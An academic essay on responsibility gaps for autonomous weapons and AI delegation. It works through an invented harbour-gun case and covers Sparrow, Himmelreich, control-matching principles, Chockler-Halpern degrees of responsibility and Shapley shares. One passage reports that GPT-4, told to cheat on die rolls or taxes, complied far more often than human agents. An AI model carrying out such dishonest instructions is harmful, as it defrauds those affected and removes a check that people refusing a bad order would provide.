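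Child soldiers seem to be agents of this kind, but they are an awkward example for Sparrow. Most people would say that an officer who sends children into battle bears serious responsibility, including for the civilians they kill. Sparrow could reply that the officer is responsible for sending them but not for each killing. Even then, the officer is responsible for something very serious, and it is no longer clear that the victims' relatives have nobody to hold responsible.

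The programmers' defences are also weaker than they look. A warning shifts responsibility only to people who receive it. In the harbour case, the testers' warning about rain never reached the commander, so responsibility moved to someone in the navy rather than disappearing. The comparison with parents is loose, because parents do not build a child for a buyer's purpose or decide after testing that it is ready for sale.

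Sparrow's list of candidates leaves out the company, the ministry and the officials who approved the weapon. He also asks whether each candidate is fully responsible. It may well be unfair to hold a commander "entirely responsible" for the bombing, but the commander could still be partly responsible. Sparrow concedes in a note that other people can share some responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, so ruling out each candidate shows at most that no single person bears all of it.

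The requirement that someone can answer for the deaths has critics too. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, reports Patrick Taylor Smith's reply that human soldiers also act in ways their commanders neither ordered nor could have anticipated, and that deaths for which nobody answers are routine in war. Sparrow can say that a soldier is usually to blame in those cases. Still, civilians in the area might reasonably prefer an autonomous weapon that would kill far fewer of them than soldiers do, even if nobody could answer for the deaths it caused.

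### Himmelreich's reply: control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and argues that commanders have it. He proposes a sufficient condition called "robust tracking control". A person has control over whether an outcome *x* occurs if:

1. there is an order the person can give, such that
2. if they gave it, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
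3. if they did not give it, *x* would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

An order here is any way of giving the machine its task. Under the third condition, making an outcome more likely is not enough. Himmelreich models this on regulative control, so it requires more of the commander than guidance control does, but doesn't require the machine to respond to moral reasons.

If a commander orders a reliable autonomous aircraft to bomb a specific enemy compound at a set time, the compound's destruction depends on the order in the required way, so the commander controls it. But the commander might instead order the aircraft to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, with no further communication. If the aircraft then bombs a particular convoy, the second condition fails, because in similar situations it would have bombed something else or nothing, and so the commander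 does not control this "particular outcome".

Himmelreich argues that the commander does control a "probabilistic outcome", in which the aircraft is on patrol and bombs either some target or none. If the commander gives the order, any of these results becomes possible, and if the commander withholds the weapon, it puts nobody in the region at risk. Both conditionals are therefore true of the wider outcome.

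Himmelreich specifies in a note that the outcome includes the weapon's deployment, which depends on the commander's order. If the outcome were only that the aircraft bombs either something or nothing, the condition would fail, because that would be true with or without the order. In effect, the commander controls whether the people in the region are exposed to the risk, which is a serious matter even though it is less than control over who dies.

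Two more cases are meant to show that this is enough to make someone at least partly responsible. In the first, a killer starts a machine that kills one of his two captives at random. He cannot control which one dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Unlike the commander, however, he wanted a death and was certain to get one. In the second, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers on a risky mission to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader wanted everyone to survive and may even have made the right decision, but still has to answer for it.

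Responsibility in this argument therefore means answerability, which is a duty to justify the decision and perhaps to apologise. The commander may also be blameworthy, depending on the evidence available, the duties of the role, and whether the decision was negligent or reckless.

Himmelreich also concedes that the commander is not responsible for this particular bombing, because he holds that responsibility requires control and that the commander did not control this bombing. Others hold the commander responsible for it, either by using a weaker notion of control or by accepting responsibility without control. Sparrow wanted someone to answer for each death. On Himmelreich's view, a victim's relatives can ask why the commander exposed that person to that risk, but they cannot expect a reason why that person died rather than another. Relatives of someone killed by a stray shell cannot expect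 one either.

Himmelreich limits the claim to cases in which the commander has a real choice, and in which deploying the weapon carries a risk of harm and withholding it does not. Read strictly, this limit excludes the harbour case, where switching the gun off would have exposed ships to attack. The reply can still be adapted to that case, because manual mode was available and only automatic mode carried the risk of a shot that no sailor had approved. Himmelreich also assumes that commanders' areas of control do not overlap. If a superior would have ordered automatic mode anyway, the third condition fails for the base commander. Whether the base commander had control would then be an open question, because the definition gives only a sufficient condition.

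Himmelreich's larger omission is the knowledge condition, which he sets aside in his main argument and returns to only briefly, to suggest that commanders will probably meet it. His reasons are that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, that armed forces test weapons and tell commanders how often they fail, and that people must take more care to inform themselves when more is at stake. He does not consider these reasons conclusive.

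The harbour case shows the difficulty, because the commander knew that the gun could make mistakes but had not received the rain warning. If knowing that errors are possible is enough, every commander meets the condition, and ignorance could hardly ever be an excuse. If the commander must know about the circumstances that make errors likely, missing information can still produce a responsibility gap, though in this case whoever left out the warning would still bear some responsibility. Himmelreich also leaves open how improbable a result can be and still count as part of the outcome that a commander controls.

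### Whether the gap is real, and whether it matters

Some philosophers think the worry is misplaced. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no such gap, because practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new kinds of machine. Peter Königs asks defenders of the gap to say exactly when it arises and why it would be bad. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some gaps are welcome. When every option involves a serious moral loss, handing the choice to a machine may spare a person a heavy burden. This argument is more attractive for a hospital official who has to ration treatment than for a commander, because the commander's burden gives the people in the firing area some protection.

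Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it to someone, which contradicts the definition.

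The argument works against that definition, but Himmelreich defines a gap differently. For him, a gap exists if a machine that is not a moral agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been responsible. This definition involves no contradiction. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that a human adult is the wrong comparison, because a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, and nobody thinks there is blame left over when a young child breaks something. Their comparison seems right about the machine, but when a child does serious harm, people ask who was supposed to be watching.

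They argue that people see responsibility gaps because they overlook two possibilities. The harm may be an accident for which blame is not fitting, or someone may be indirectly to blame because of an earlier mistake, as a drunk driver is. With machines, the person who made the earlier mistake may be an engineer or regulator far from the scene. Anyone who sets up a machine to do wrong in the hope of escaping blame is indirectly to blame because they set it up, so using a machine does not let them escape blame.

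In their view, the real problem is a "control gap", which an agent has when its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. They connect these gaps to risk. A drunk driver poses an unacceptable risk even if nothing happens, whereas a careful driver blinded by the sun may kill someone without having posed such a risk. The people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps, for example through safety engineering or meaningful human control.

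This definition is useful in practice because people can look for a control gap before anyone is hurt. The navy could have found one in the harbour gun by reading the test report. But the definition depends on how much risk is morally acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller face the same question in an account that Oimann describes, where they compare weapons to bridges. Someone is responsible if a bridge falls in conditions it was supposed to withstand, but perhaps nobody is if it falls in a storm too rare to reasonably build for. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the hard part is setting a fair standard for machines whose behaviour is difficult to foresee. They also warn against leaving that standard to technical experts, whose idea of reasonable care may differ from that of the people at risk.

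### Several gaps, which can close separately

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, three of which can exist even when somebody deserves blame. A *culpability gap* arises when nobody deserves blame for a harm because the people involved have legitimate excuses. A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot understand and explain to one another what they and their machines did, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a computer's diagnosis. A *public accountability gap* arises when a public body cannot or will not explain its decisions to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor keeps the software secret. An *active responsibility gap* arises when people do not know that they have duties to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil them.

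In 2016, Danaher described a further problem, the *retribution gap*. People who suffer a serious wrong often want to see someone punished, but after a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. This gap can be most painful when a sound inquiry has cleared everybody, and it creates a temptation to find a scapegoat.

The harbour case, with some changes, shows how each gap could survive the closing of another.

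| Gap that remains | What has already happened | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | The state compensates the family | Everyone involved had a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | The commander accepts blame for extending the firing area | Nobody can explain why the gun classified the boat as hostile |
| Public accountability | The engineers explain the error to the navy | The navy keeps the explanation secret |
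| Active responsibility | A court convicts the commander | Nobody in the navy sees it as their job to pass on test warnings |
| Retribution | The family receives payment and a full explanation | The family wants someone punished, and nobody deserves it |

Single remedies therefore tend to disappoint. Explaining an algorithm after a death does not show that anyone could have predicted its behaviour, so it may leave the culpability gap open. Culpability also does not always require such an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a suitably trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the civilians it kills. Liability without fault compensates victims but does not settle who is to blame, and a rich company may pay and carry on as before.

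The payment may also leave victims unsure what to feel about the harm. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers the problem from the victims' side and gives an important role to reactive attitudes, which are people's responses, such as resentment and gratitude, to how others treat them.

### Nobody to blame, or nobody identified

The replies to Matthias and Sparrow show that people can still be responsible when a machine made the choice, but they do not show that somebody is always to blame. Oimann separates easy cases, in which a person uses a machine to commit a crime, from hard cases, in which a machine does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly, and only the hard cases can leave nobody to blame.

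The harbour shooting was not a hard case, because the commander extended the firing area beyond the closed zone and someone in the navy failed to pass on the warning about rain. For a hard case, suppose instead that the makers had tested the gun in heavy rain and found its error rate acceptably low by a standard that was fair to fishermen. The navy had passed on every warning, and the commander had kept to the closed zone and had good reason to use automatic mode. Then a freak wave disabled a fishing boat's steering and transponder and threw it into the zone, too fast for any operator to respond. The commander would still have to explain the decision, and the state might owe compensation, but it would be wrong to blame anyone for the deaths.

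Suppose instead that someone deliberately deleted the rain warning, but forty people had access to the file and no log recorded who changed it. Someone is to blame, but the family cannot find out who. An access log or a confession would identify the culprit, whereas the freak wave case has no culprit to identify. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes a similar division of responsibility gaps into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

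When many people contribute to an outcome, a culprit can be hard to find, but that does not by itself excuse any of them. Oimann notes that even with perfect knowledge of who did what, it may seem right to hold a group responsible and yet unfair to hold any member responsible for the whole result. If forty people had each made a small and forgivable slip in handling the warning, the family would still have to decide, even with a complete log of the slips, whether to blame forty people a little, the navy as a whole, or nobody.

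## The principle that responsibility should match control

Giving each of the forty people a little of the blame has some appeal, because each had only a little control over what happened to the rain warning. This follows the principle that responsibility should match control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list this as one of four properties of a system under meaningful human control, and say the responsibility attributed to a person should be "commensurate with that human's ability and authority to control the system".

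### What the principle requires

Ability, on their account, covers whatever a person needs, including skill, tools and time, to perceive what is happening, analyse the relevant information, choose an action and carry it out. Even a good driver has little ability to avoid a crash in a car with no steering wheel, or in one that sounds its alarm at the last second. Authority is how much control a person is permitted to exercise. A manager with the final say over hiring can still have very little control if she approves a program's recommendations without assessing the candidates herself.

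Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take the relation between these terms from a 2012 account by the engineer Frank Flemisch and several co-authors, who were designing highly automated cars. An extreme example of what they wanted to avoid is a car that does all the driving while the human keeps all the responsibility. They propose this order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that people should be responsible only for tasks they have the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. At one point they reverse the order of authority and ability, apparently by mistake. They add that people who exert more control should carry more responsibility.

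The inequalities only set a ceiling, so a navy could satisfy them by holding nobody responsible for anything. The added requirement that more control brings more responsibility rules that out, but it only ranks people and does not determine how large each person's share should be.

The ceiling works better for duties that an organisation assigns beforehand than for blame afterwards. Suppose a visitor to the harbour control room had stood beside the stop button for a full minute, seen that the approaching boat was carrying children, and done nothing. Most people would blame him even though he had no authority to touch the button, which suggests that in an emergency the ability to act may be enough for blame.

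### The argument for proportion

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had control over it.
2. Control comes in degrees.
3. Fairness requires blame to differ where people differ in what makes them deserve it.
4. So, other things being equal, people who had less control deserve less blame.

Oimann notes that the responsibility gap rests on the premise that blame requires control. Some of the objections below deny that premise. It is hard to dispute that control comes in degrees, because people's time, information and power to intervene can vary so much.

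The conclusion does not follow from these two premises alone. In most countries people must reach a certain age to vote, and age comes in degrees, but a sixty-year-old does not get more votes than a twenty-year-old. The argument therefore depends on the premise about fairness, read to mean that the degree of control is part of what makes people deserve blame. Ordinary excuses give that reading some support. An operator with nine seconds and three screens has a good excuse for missing a fishing boat. The excuse is weaker with a minute and one screen, and almost gone with ten minutes.

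### Control as a threshold

A rival view treats control as a threshold that a person must meet to be fairly blamed. Once it is met, the amount of blame depends on other things, such as what the person intended, how careless they were and how much was at stake. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of moderate responsiveness to reasons fits this view, since it does not tie greater responsiveness to greater blame.

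Intentional wrongs favour the threshold view. Suppose two marksmen commit murder from the same motives, one from across a table and the other from a mile away in a gusting wind. The distant marksman had far less control over whether the bullet would hit, but nobody would think him less of a murderer. A defender of proportion could say that control sets the maximum blame and motives decide how much of it a person deserves. But since the marksmen have the same motives, the distant one would still deserve less blame. It seems better to concede that proportion fails for harms that people intend to cause.

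The principle that responsibility should match control is more plausible for harms that nobody intended, which include most of the difficult cases of delegated machine action. In these cases the complaint is usually that someone failed to prevent the harm, and what we can fairly expect people to prevent depends on how much they could have done. A threshold theorist can accept this and say that the operator's lack of time makes the lapse less careless. The two views then agree on how much the operator is to blame and differ only in their explanation.

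The threshold and proportional views still differ on people with very little control. If nine seconds falls below the threshold, the operator deserves no blame on the threshold view and a small amount on the proportional one. If everybody who contributed to a death falls below it, nobody is to blame on the threshold view, while many people each deserve a little blame on a strictly proportional view. Both results are uncomfortable, but blaming someone for an opportunity that barely existed seems worse. The most defensible version of the principle probably combines the two views, so that people below a minimum level of control deserve no blame and, above that minimum, blame for unintended harms rises with control.

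### Two ways to repair a mismatch

When one person is responsible for an action that another controls, an organisation can move the responsibility to the person with control or give control to the person responsible. Suppose the navy's rules hold the operator responsible for every shot in automatic mode. The navy could instead hold the commander responsible, since the commander chooses the mode and the firing area. Or it could keep the rules and give the operator a single screen, a link to the harbour radio and a gun that waits longer before firing.

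Moving responsibility to match control may take only a new paragraph in the standing orders, but it has to happen before the harm. Once the boat has sunk, an inquiry can find out who was to blame, but it cannot decide to transfer the blame to someone else. Moving responsibility also works only if somebody has the control. It will not help if the engineers control one part of the gun's behaviour, the commander controls another, and nobody controls how the parts combine.

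A person's ability to control an automated system depends heavily on how others have designed the system and its surroundings, as Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* tells software teams to assign responsibility only where control exists. It says that a review of a software agent's work is only advice if the agent's change can still go ahead after the reviewer rejects it. To be effective, the review has to be connected to something that stops the change.

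Giving a human more authority over automation is not always an improvement. The engineers Inagaki and Sheridan dispute the common rule that the human must have final authority, because who should have it depends on the context and human capabilities are limited. If an incoming missile leaves two seconds to respond, giving a sailor a veto adds little safety and exposes the sailor to blame.

Control can also weaken after an organisation has provided it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that drivers with nothing to do may lose both their skill and their awareness of the road, and that drivers with steering assistance may start to speed. A supervisor who could do the job when the system was new may be unable to do it a year later, even if the rules and equipment are the same.

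### Giving up control to escape blame

If less control means less blame, people have a reason to give up control. A commander who wants every small boat kept away, but would rather not order anyone to fire on fishermen, might set a gun to "maximum protection" and let it select the targets.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments on what people do when they can give vague instructions of this kind. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned between one and six US cents per roll, depending on the number reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

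| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

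In a second experiment, 801 people received similar tasks, but those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. Among those who delegated, the rates were much the same.

The dial probably makes the last figure look somewhat worse than it is, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, adds that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible.

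These results support only part of the objection. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when they could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method they were offered. People behaved worse when they could be vague, but there was no sign that they sought out the chance to be. A supplementary study gives better evidence that people seek out a convenient delegate. Participants chose an agent based on its past reports, and they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. People chose delegates this way before AI, too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who chose someone to share out money on their behalf tended to pick whoever would give the least away.

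But the same paper also reports that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. So delegation does not seem to corrupt people in general, and its effects depend a good deal on the incentives and on how people give their instructions. An online study of Americans with a few cents at stake is also very different from a decision about lethal force.

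Köbis and colleagues also compared human and machine delegates that received written instructions. When told to cheat fully on the die rolls, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for the AI model GPT-4. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, the figures were 26% and 61%. GPT-4 is now old, so its rates are weak evidence about current systems. The human refusals matter more, since people refused even though it cost them money. An organisation that replaces subordinates with machines may lose people who would have refused a bad order.

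Defenders of the principle can answer the objection by treating these people like the drunk driver, whose blame traces back to an earlier choice. Flemisch and colleagues quote the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. A driver who climbs into the back seat of a moving car breaks this rule before any crash, and blame can match the control the driver had before giving it up. Likewise, participants who turned the dial towards profit had complete control over the dial.

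Danaher points out that the law already takes a similar view of people who get others to do wrong for them, and has several doctrines to stop them escaping responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) extends the reply to institutions, arguing that any accountability gap created by AI results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". That fits the missing rain warning well, but it goes too far as a claim about every gap, because a freak wave can cause a death without anyone having made a deliberate or negligent choice.

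Giving up control is culpable only where someone had a duty to keep it. A pilot does nothing wrong by handing a landing in fog to an autopilot that lands more safely. An employer who lets a program sort the post has no duty to sort it by hand. Deciding whether someone was wrong to give up control therefore requires knowing what they were supposed to keep control of, and that does not follow from the principle that responsibility should match control.

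### Luck

Suppose two base commanders extend their firing areas beyond the closed zone on the same evening and for the same reasons. One commander's gun kills two fishermen, while no civilian boat comes near the other's. Most people would blame the first commander more, although the only difference was where fishermen happened to seek shelter. People judge one another partly on matters outside anyone's control, a problem that the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous in the 1970s as moral luck.

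One answer is that both commanders deserve equal blame because they exposed people to the same risk, and Himmelreich thinks this exposure is what a commander controls. The first commander would still owe the family an explanation and an apology, and the state would owe them compensation, but these duties would not add to the commander's blame. This position is coherent, but it has the awkward consequence that the second commander is as blameworthy as someone whose order killed two people. Anyone who cannot accept that has to accept that outcomes add to blame, and therefore that responsibility does not exactly match control.

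Luck is a weaker excuse for organisations than for individuals. A commander with one such gun on one evening may be able to blame a death on bad luck, but a navy that runs these guns in forty harbours for ten years can expect roughly as many deaths as their error rate implies.

### Liability without control

The law sometimes makes people pay for harm they could not have prevented. Strict liability can do this. So can vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for a crash that a delivery driver caused at work. If responsibility has to match control, both may seem unjust.

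The moral case for them begins with the victims. If the navy does not pay for the fishermen's deaths, their families bear the whole loss, though they had even less control over the gun than the navy did and are much less able to absorb it. It also seems fair that those who benefit from a dangerous activity should pay for the damage it does. And a party that knows it will have to pay has a reason to look for precautions that a court would never have thought to demand.

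Liability without fault can ruin someone who did nothing wrong, such as a small supplier that made one part with all possible care. It can also hide whether the conduct was careful or careless, because the victim may receive the same sum either way and never learn which it was. The argument that such liability encourages precautions also fails if the party that pays had no further precautions to take.

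Much of the conflict disappears if the principle governs only blame and punishment, and other considerations determine compensation. Parents may pay for a neighbour's window that their child broke without having been bad parents. Strict and vicarious liability are also more closely tied to control than they first appear, because employers and manufacturers control the activity, if not the particular accident. The employer could not have stopped the delivery driver's mistake as it happened, but it hires and trains drivers and sets their schedules. A manufacturer decides whether to sell a product at all.

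Punishment is different, because it condemns the person who suffers it. Imprisoning the operator for a shot that no operator could have stopped would be unjust even if it made other operators more alert.

### Responsibility accepted in advance

If nobody had enough control over what a machine did, perhaps someone could agree beforehand to answer for it. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does, even if only this agreement connects them to its actions, and in return enjoys the prestige of the office. Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in war, and offer this as an option he overlooked.

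Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose something similar, the "moral gambit", which *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023) examines in detail. The people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do things nobody can predict, and by going ahead they accept moral responsibility for those things too. Taddeo and Blanchard want them to do this willingly and with a good understanding of the system, and recommend audits and a process for correcting mistakes. They would allow the gambit only with non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones people would be gambling with others' lives.

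A signature can create obligations. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend fails to pay, even though the guarantor did not default. An admiral who signs for a gun may likewise owe an explanation to the family of a man it kills, and perhaps a resignation to the navy. It is much harder to see how signing could make the admiral blameworthy for a shot that no reasonable care would have prevented. The moral gambit handles this problem better because the people who take it also decide whether to build or use the weapon, so they answer for a risk they chose. The signer of a blank check may have had no such choice. In either case, an officer may not accept responsibility very willingly if refusing would end their career.

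Chomanski doubts that armed forces would enforce such agreements. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake, and nobody was punished. According to an Amnesty International report he cites, few such cases reach court because American commanders decide whether a case goes to trial and have little reason to pursue one that might call their own conduct into question.

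Chomanski also considers what would happen if enforcement worked. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to recommend approving a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Chomanski fears that officers would likewise leave a weapon unused when it could have saved lives, because they would be blamed for any harm it did but rarely for harm it might have prevented.

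Weak enforcement is a problem for any scheme of responsibility, including one based on control. People are more likely to be too cautious when they accept responsibility in advance for what they cannot foresee, because they can be blamed however careful they are. If blame depends on control, a commander who has taken every reasonable precaution has much less to fear from switching on an autonomous weapon.

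## Dividing responsibility among several contributors

A commander who takes every reasonable precaution is still only one of the people whose decisions lead to a shot. Investigators may accept that responsibility should match control and still not know how much responsibility each person bears, or whether one person's share shrinks when another's grows.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that when many officials contribute to a policy in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official personally caused and chose.

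The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount, she named it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. Porter and colleagues think AI makes the problem worse because so many people influence how a system behaves.

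In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that inquiries can identify responsible individuals more often than people assume, partly because some common excuses are bad, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Suppose three officers were available that evening and any of them would have extended the firing area. If the excuse works for the officer who gave the order, it would have worked for either of the others, so nobody would be responsible even though one of them gave the order. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. It may be hard to say who caused "the harbour disaster", but much easier to say who left the rain warning out of the standing orders.

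Thompson finds that the harm often seems far greater than all the individual faults put together, even after an inquiry has blamed everyone it fairly can. He proposes appointing people to look for defects in an organisation's structure and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this job, it will be clear whom to blame next time. They need to be both independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict because the people who know an organisation best often have friends in it. Thompson also wants inquiries to name individuals who made mistakes, and criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deciding not to. One of its chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have torn the commission apart.

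### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

The mismatch between small faults and a huge harm is puzzling mainly if everyone's blame has to add up to the size of the harm. People often talk as if it does, and as if each additional culprit leaves less for the others.

Suppose two sailors sit at separate consoles, each with a working button that stops the gun. For a full minute, both can see that the approaching boat is carrying children, and both know that one press would stop the gun, but neither presses. If only one sailor had been on duty, he would have been fully to blame. It is hard to see why he should be only half to blame because a colleague did the same wrong, since he knew just as much and had just as good a chance to save the children. If blame did divide in this way, wrongdoers could reduce theirs by recruiting accomplices.

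Compensation is different, because it has to add up to the loss. If the children's families are owed €1 million, the two sailors (or more likely the navy) should not pay €2 million. When a jury divides fault into percentages, they likewise cannot total more than 100. So each sailor can be fully to blame while owing half the compensation.

Other people can still affect how much blame someone deserves by changing what that person could do or know. If the second sailor had called out that he had already pressed his button, the first would have had a good excuse. But that excuse would depend on what the first sailor reasonably believed, so it would have been just as good if a faulty indicator light had led him to the same belief.

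The forty people who mishandled the rain warning can be judged in the same way. If each made a small, forgivable slip, each deserves only a little blame because the slip was small, not because thirty-nine others were involved. If each knew that the warning wasn't getting through and that a single email would fix the problem, all forty may be seriously to blame. The number of recipients matters only indirectly, since someone on a list of forty may reasonably assume that somebody else has handled the message.

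### Counting the changes needed

Several researchers have tried to measure contributions with a formula. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a "degree of responsibility". A contributor who was not a cause of the outcome scores 0. A contributor who was a cause scores

1/(k + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this contributor. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one more vote mattered, so each scores 1/6.

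The harbour numbers in the rest of this section are invented. Suppose the shot required both a classifier error and a missed veto by the operator. Correcting either would have saved the boat, so each scores 1. In the earlier variation, the radar rule and the camera classifier were each enough to release the gun. Correcting one fault would have saved the boat only if the other had also been corrected. That is one other change, so *k* is 1 and each fault scores 1/2.

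The scores show how close each contributor was to being decisive, which is useful to safety engineers. They are not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. If three safeguards all work and any one would have been enough to save a boat, each scores 1/3 for its survival, and the boat would have survived the failure of any two. If all three fail and the boat is lost, each failure scores 1, because any one safeguard would have prevented the loss. Adding safeguards therefore makes the harbour safer without reducing the score of anyone who lets theirs fail.

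The measure is a worse guide to blame when each contribution was enough by itself to cause the outcome. Two saboteurs who separately rig the gun to fire on the same boat score 1/2 each, whereas a lone saboteur would score 1. That is hard to accept for the same reason as in the case of the two sailors.

The scores also depend on how much detail the causal model includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. In a simple model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy scores 1/2. In a better model that also records whose rock hit, Suzy scores 1 and Billy 0. But Suzy's score returns to 1/2 if the analyst excludes the unlikely possibility that Billy, a perfect shot, would have missed. In the harbour, a log might show that the camera classifier triggered the gun a fraction of a second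 before the radar rule could. If the model included this detail, the classifier could score 1 and the radar rule 0, although they were equally faulty.

Causal scores cannot show who did wrong, either. The fishing boat would have survived if its skipper had not run for shelter, so the skipper's decision scores 1 for his own death, the same as the commander's order. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter morally.

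They partly account for knowledge through a separate "degree of blame". This is the average degree of responsibility across the situations a person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as any other to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

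Suppose the harbour commander thought there was a 2% chance that extending the firing area would lead to a civilian death, and that any such death would depend on the order. The commander's degree of blame is then 0.02. If the rain warning would have raised the estimate to 20%, the degree of blame based on what the commander should have known may be 0.2. Chockler and Halpern point out that either state of knowledge can be relevant in law, and that lawyers may argue about which to use, since the formula does not determine the choice.

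A person can also be at fault when the calculated degree of blame is low. A drunk driver may have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing somebody on the way home, which gives a degree of blame of 0.001 for a death. People blame the driver far more than that because there was no good reason to take the risk.

### Sharing out a total

When the shares do have to add up, the usual tool is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. For *n* contributors, if *v(S)* is the result that a group *S* achieves by itself, contributor *i* receives

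φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of contributors in the group. The second bracket is what *i* adds to that group. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group arrives before *i*.

Suppose the harbour gun would make ten errors in a year. A better design alone would prevent six, and better action by the operator alone would prevent two. Together they would prevent all ten, perhaps because the new design also gives the operator more time.

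| Order of joining | Errors the design fix averts | Errors operator action averts |
|---|---|---|
| Design first | 6 | 4 |
| Operator first | 8 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 | 3 |

The shares always add up to ten. *MACIE* (2025), a paper on explaining the behaviour of groups of software agents, lists this among the method's attractive properties. Equal contributors also get equal shares, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares from two separate problems can be added together.

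Dividing the ten avoidable errors into 7 and 3 could help the navy decide where to spend its safety budget, but these figures do not measure fault. The design fix would still get 7 if it were unaffordable or if nobody could have thought of it at the time. The shares do depend on how much a person is able to do. If the operator had a single screen and could avert five errors without the design fix, with the other figures unchanged, the shares would become 5.5 for design and 4.5 for the operator.

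The Shapley value also does not capture a difference that the degree of responsibility does. In the comparison below, *v* is 1 if a group's faults are enough for the shot to occur and 0 otherwise.

| Invented harbour case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Shot required both faults | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Either fault was enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Shot required all three faults | 1 each | 1/3 each |

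The way an analyst lists the contributors can change their shares of responsibility even when the facts stay the same. Suppose the shot required an error by the manufacturer and one by the operator, so each gets half. If the analyst then divides the manufacturer's error into one by its software team and one by its test team, and the shot required both, each of the three contributors gets a third. The manufacturer's total rises from a half to two-thirds only because the analyst counted its teams separately.

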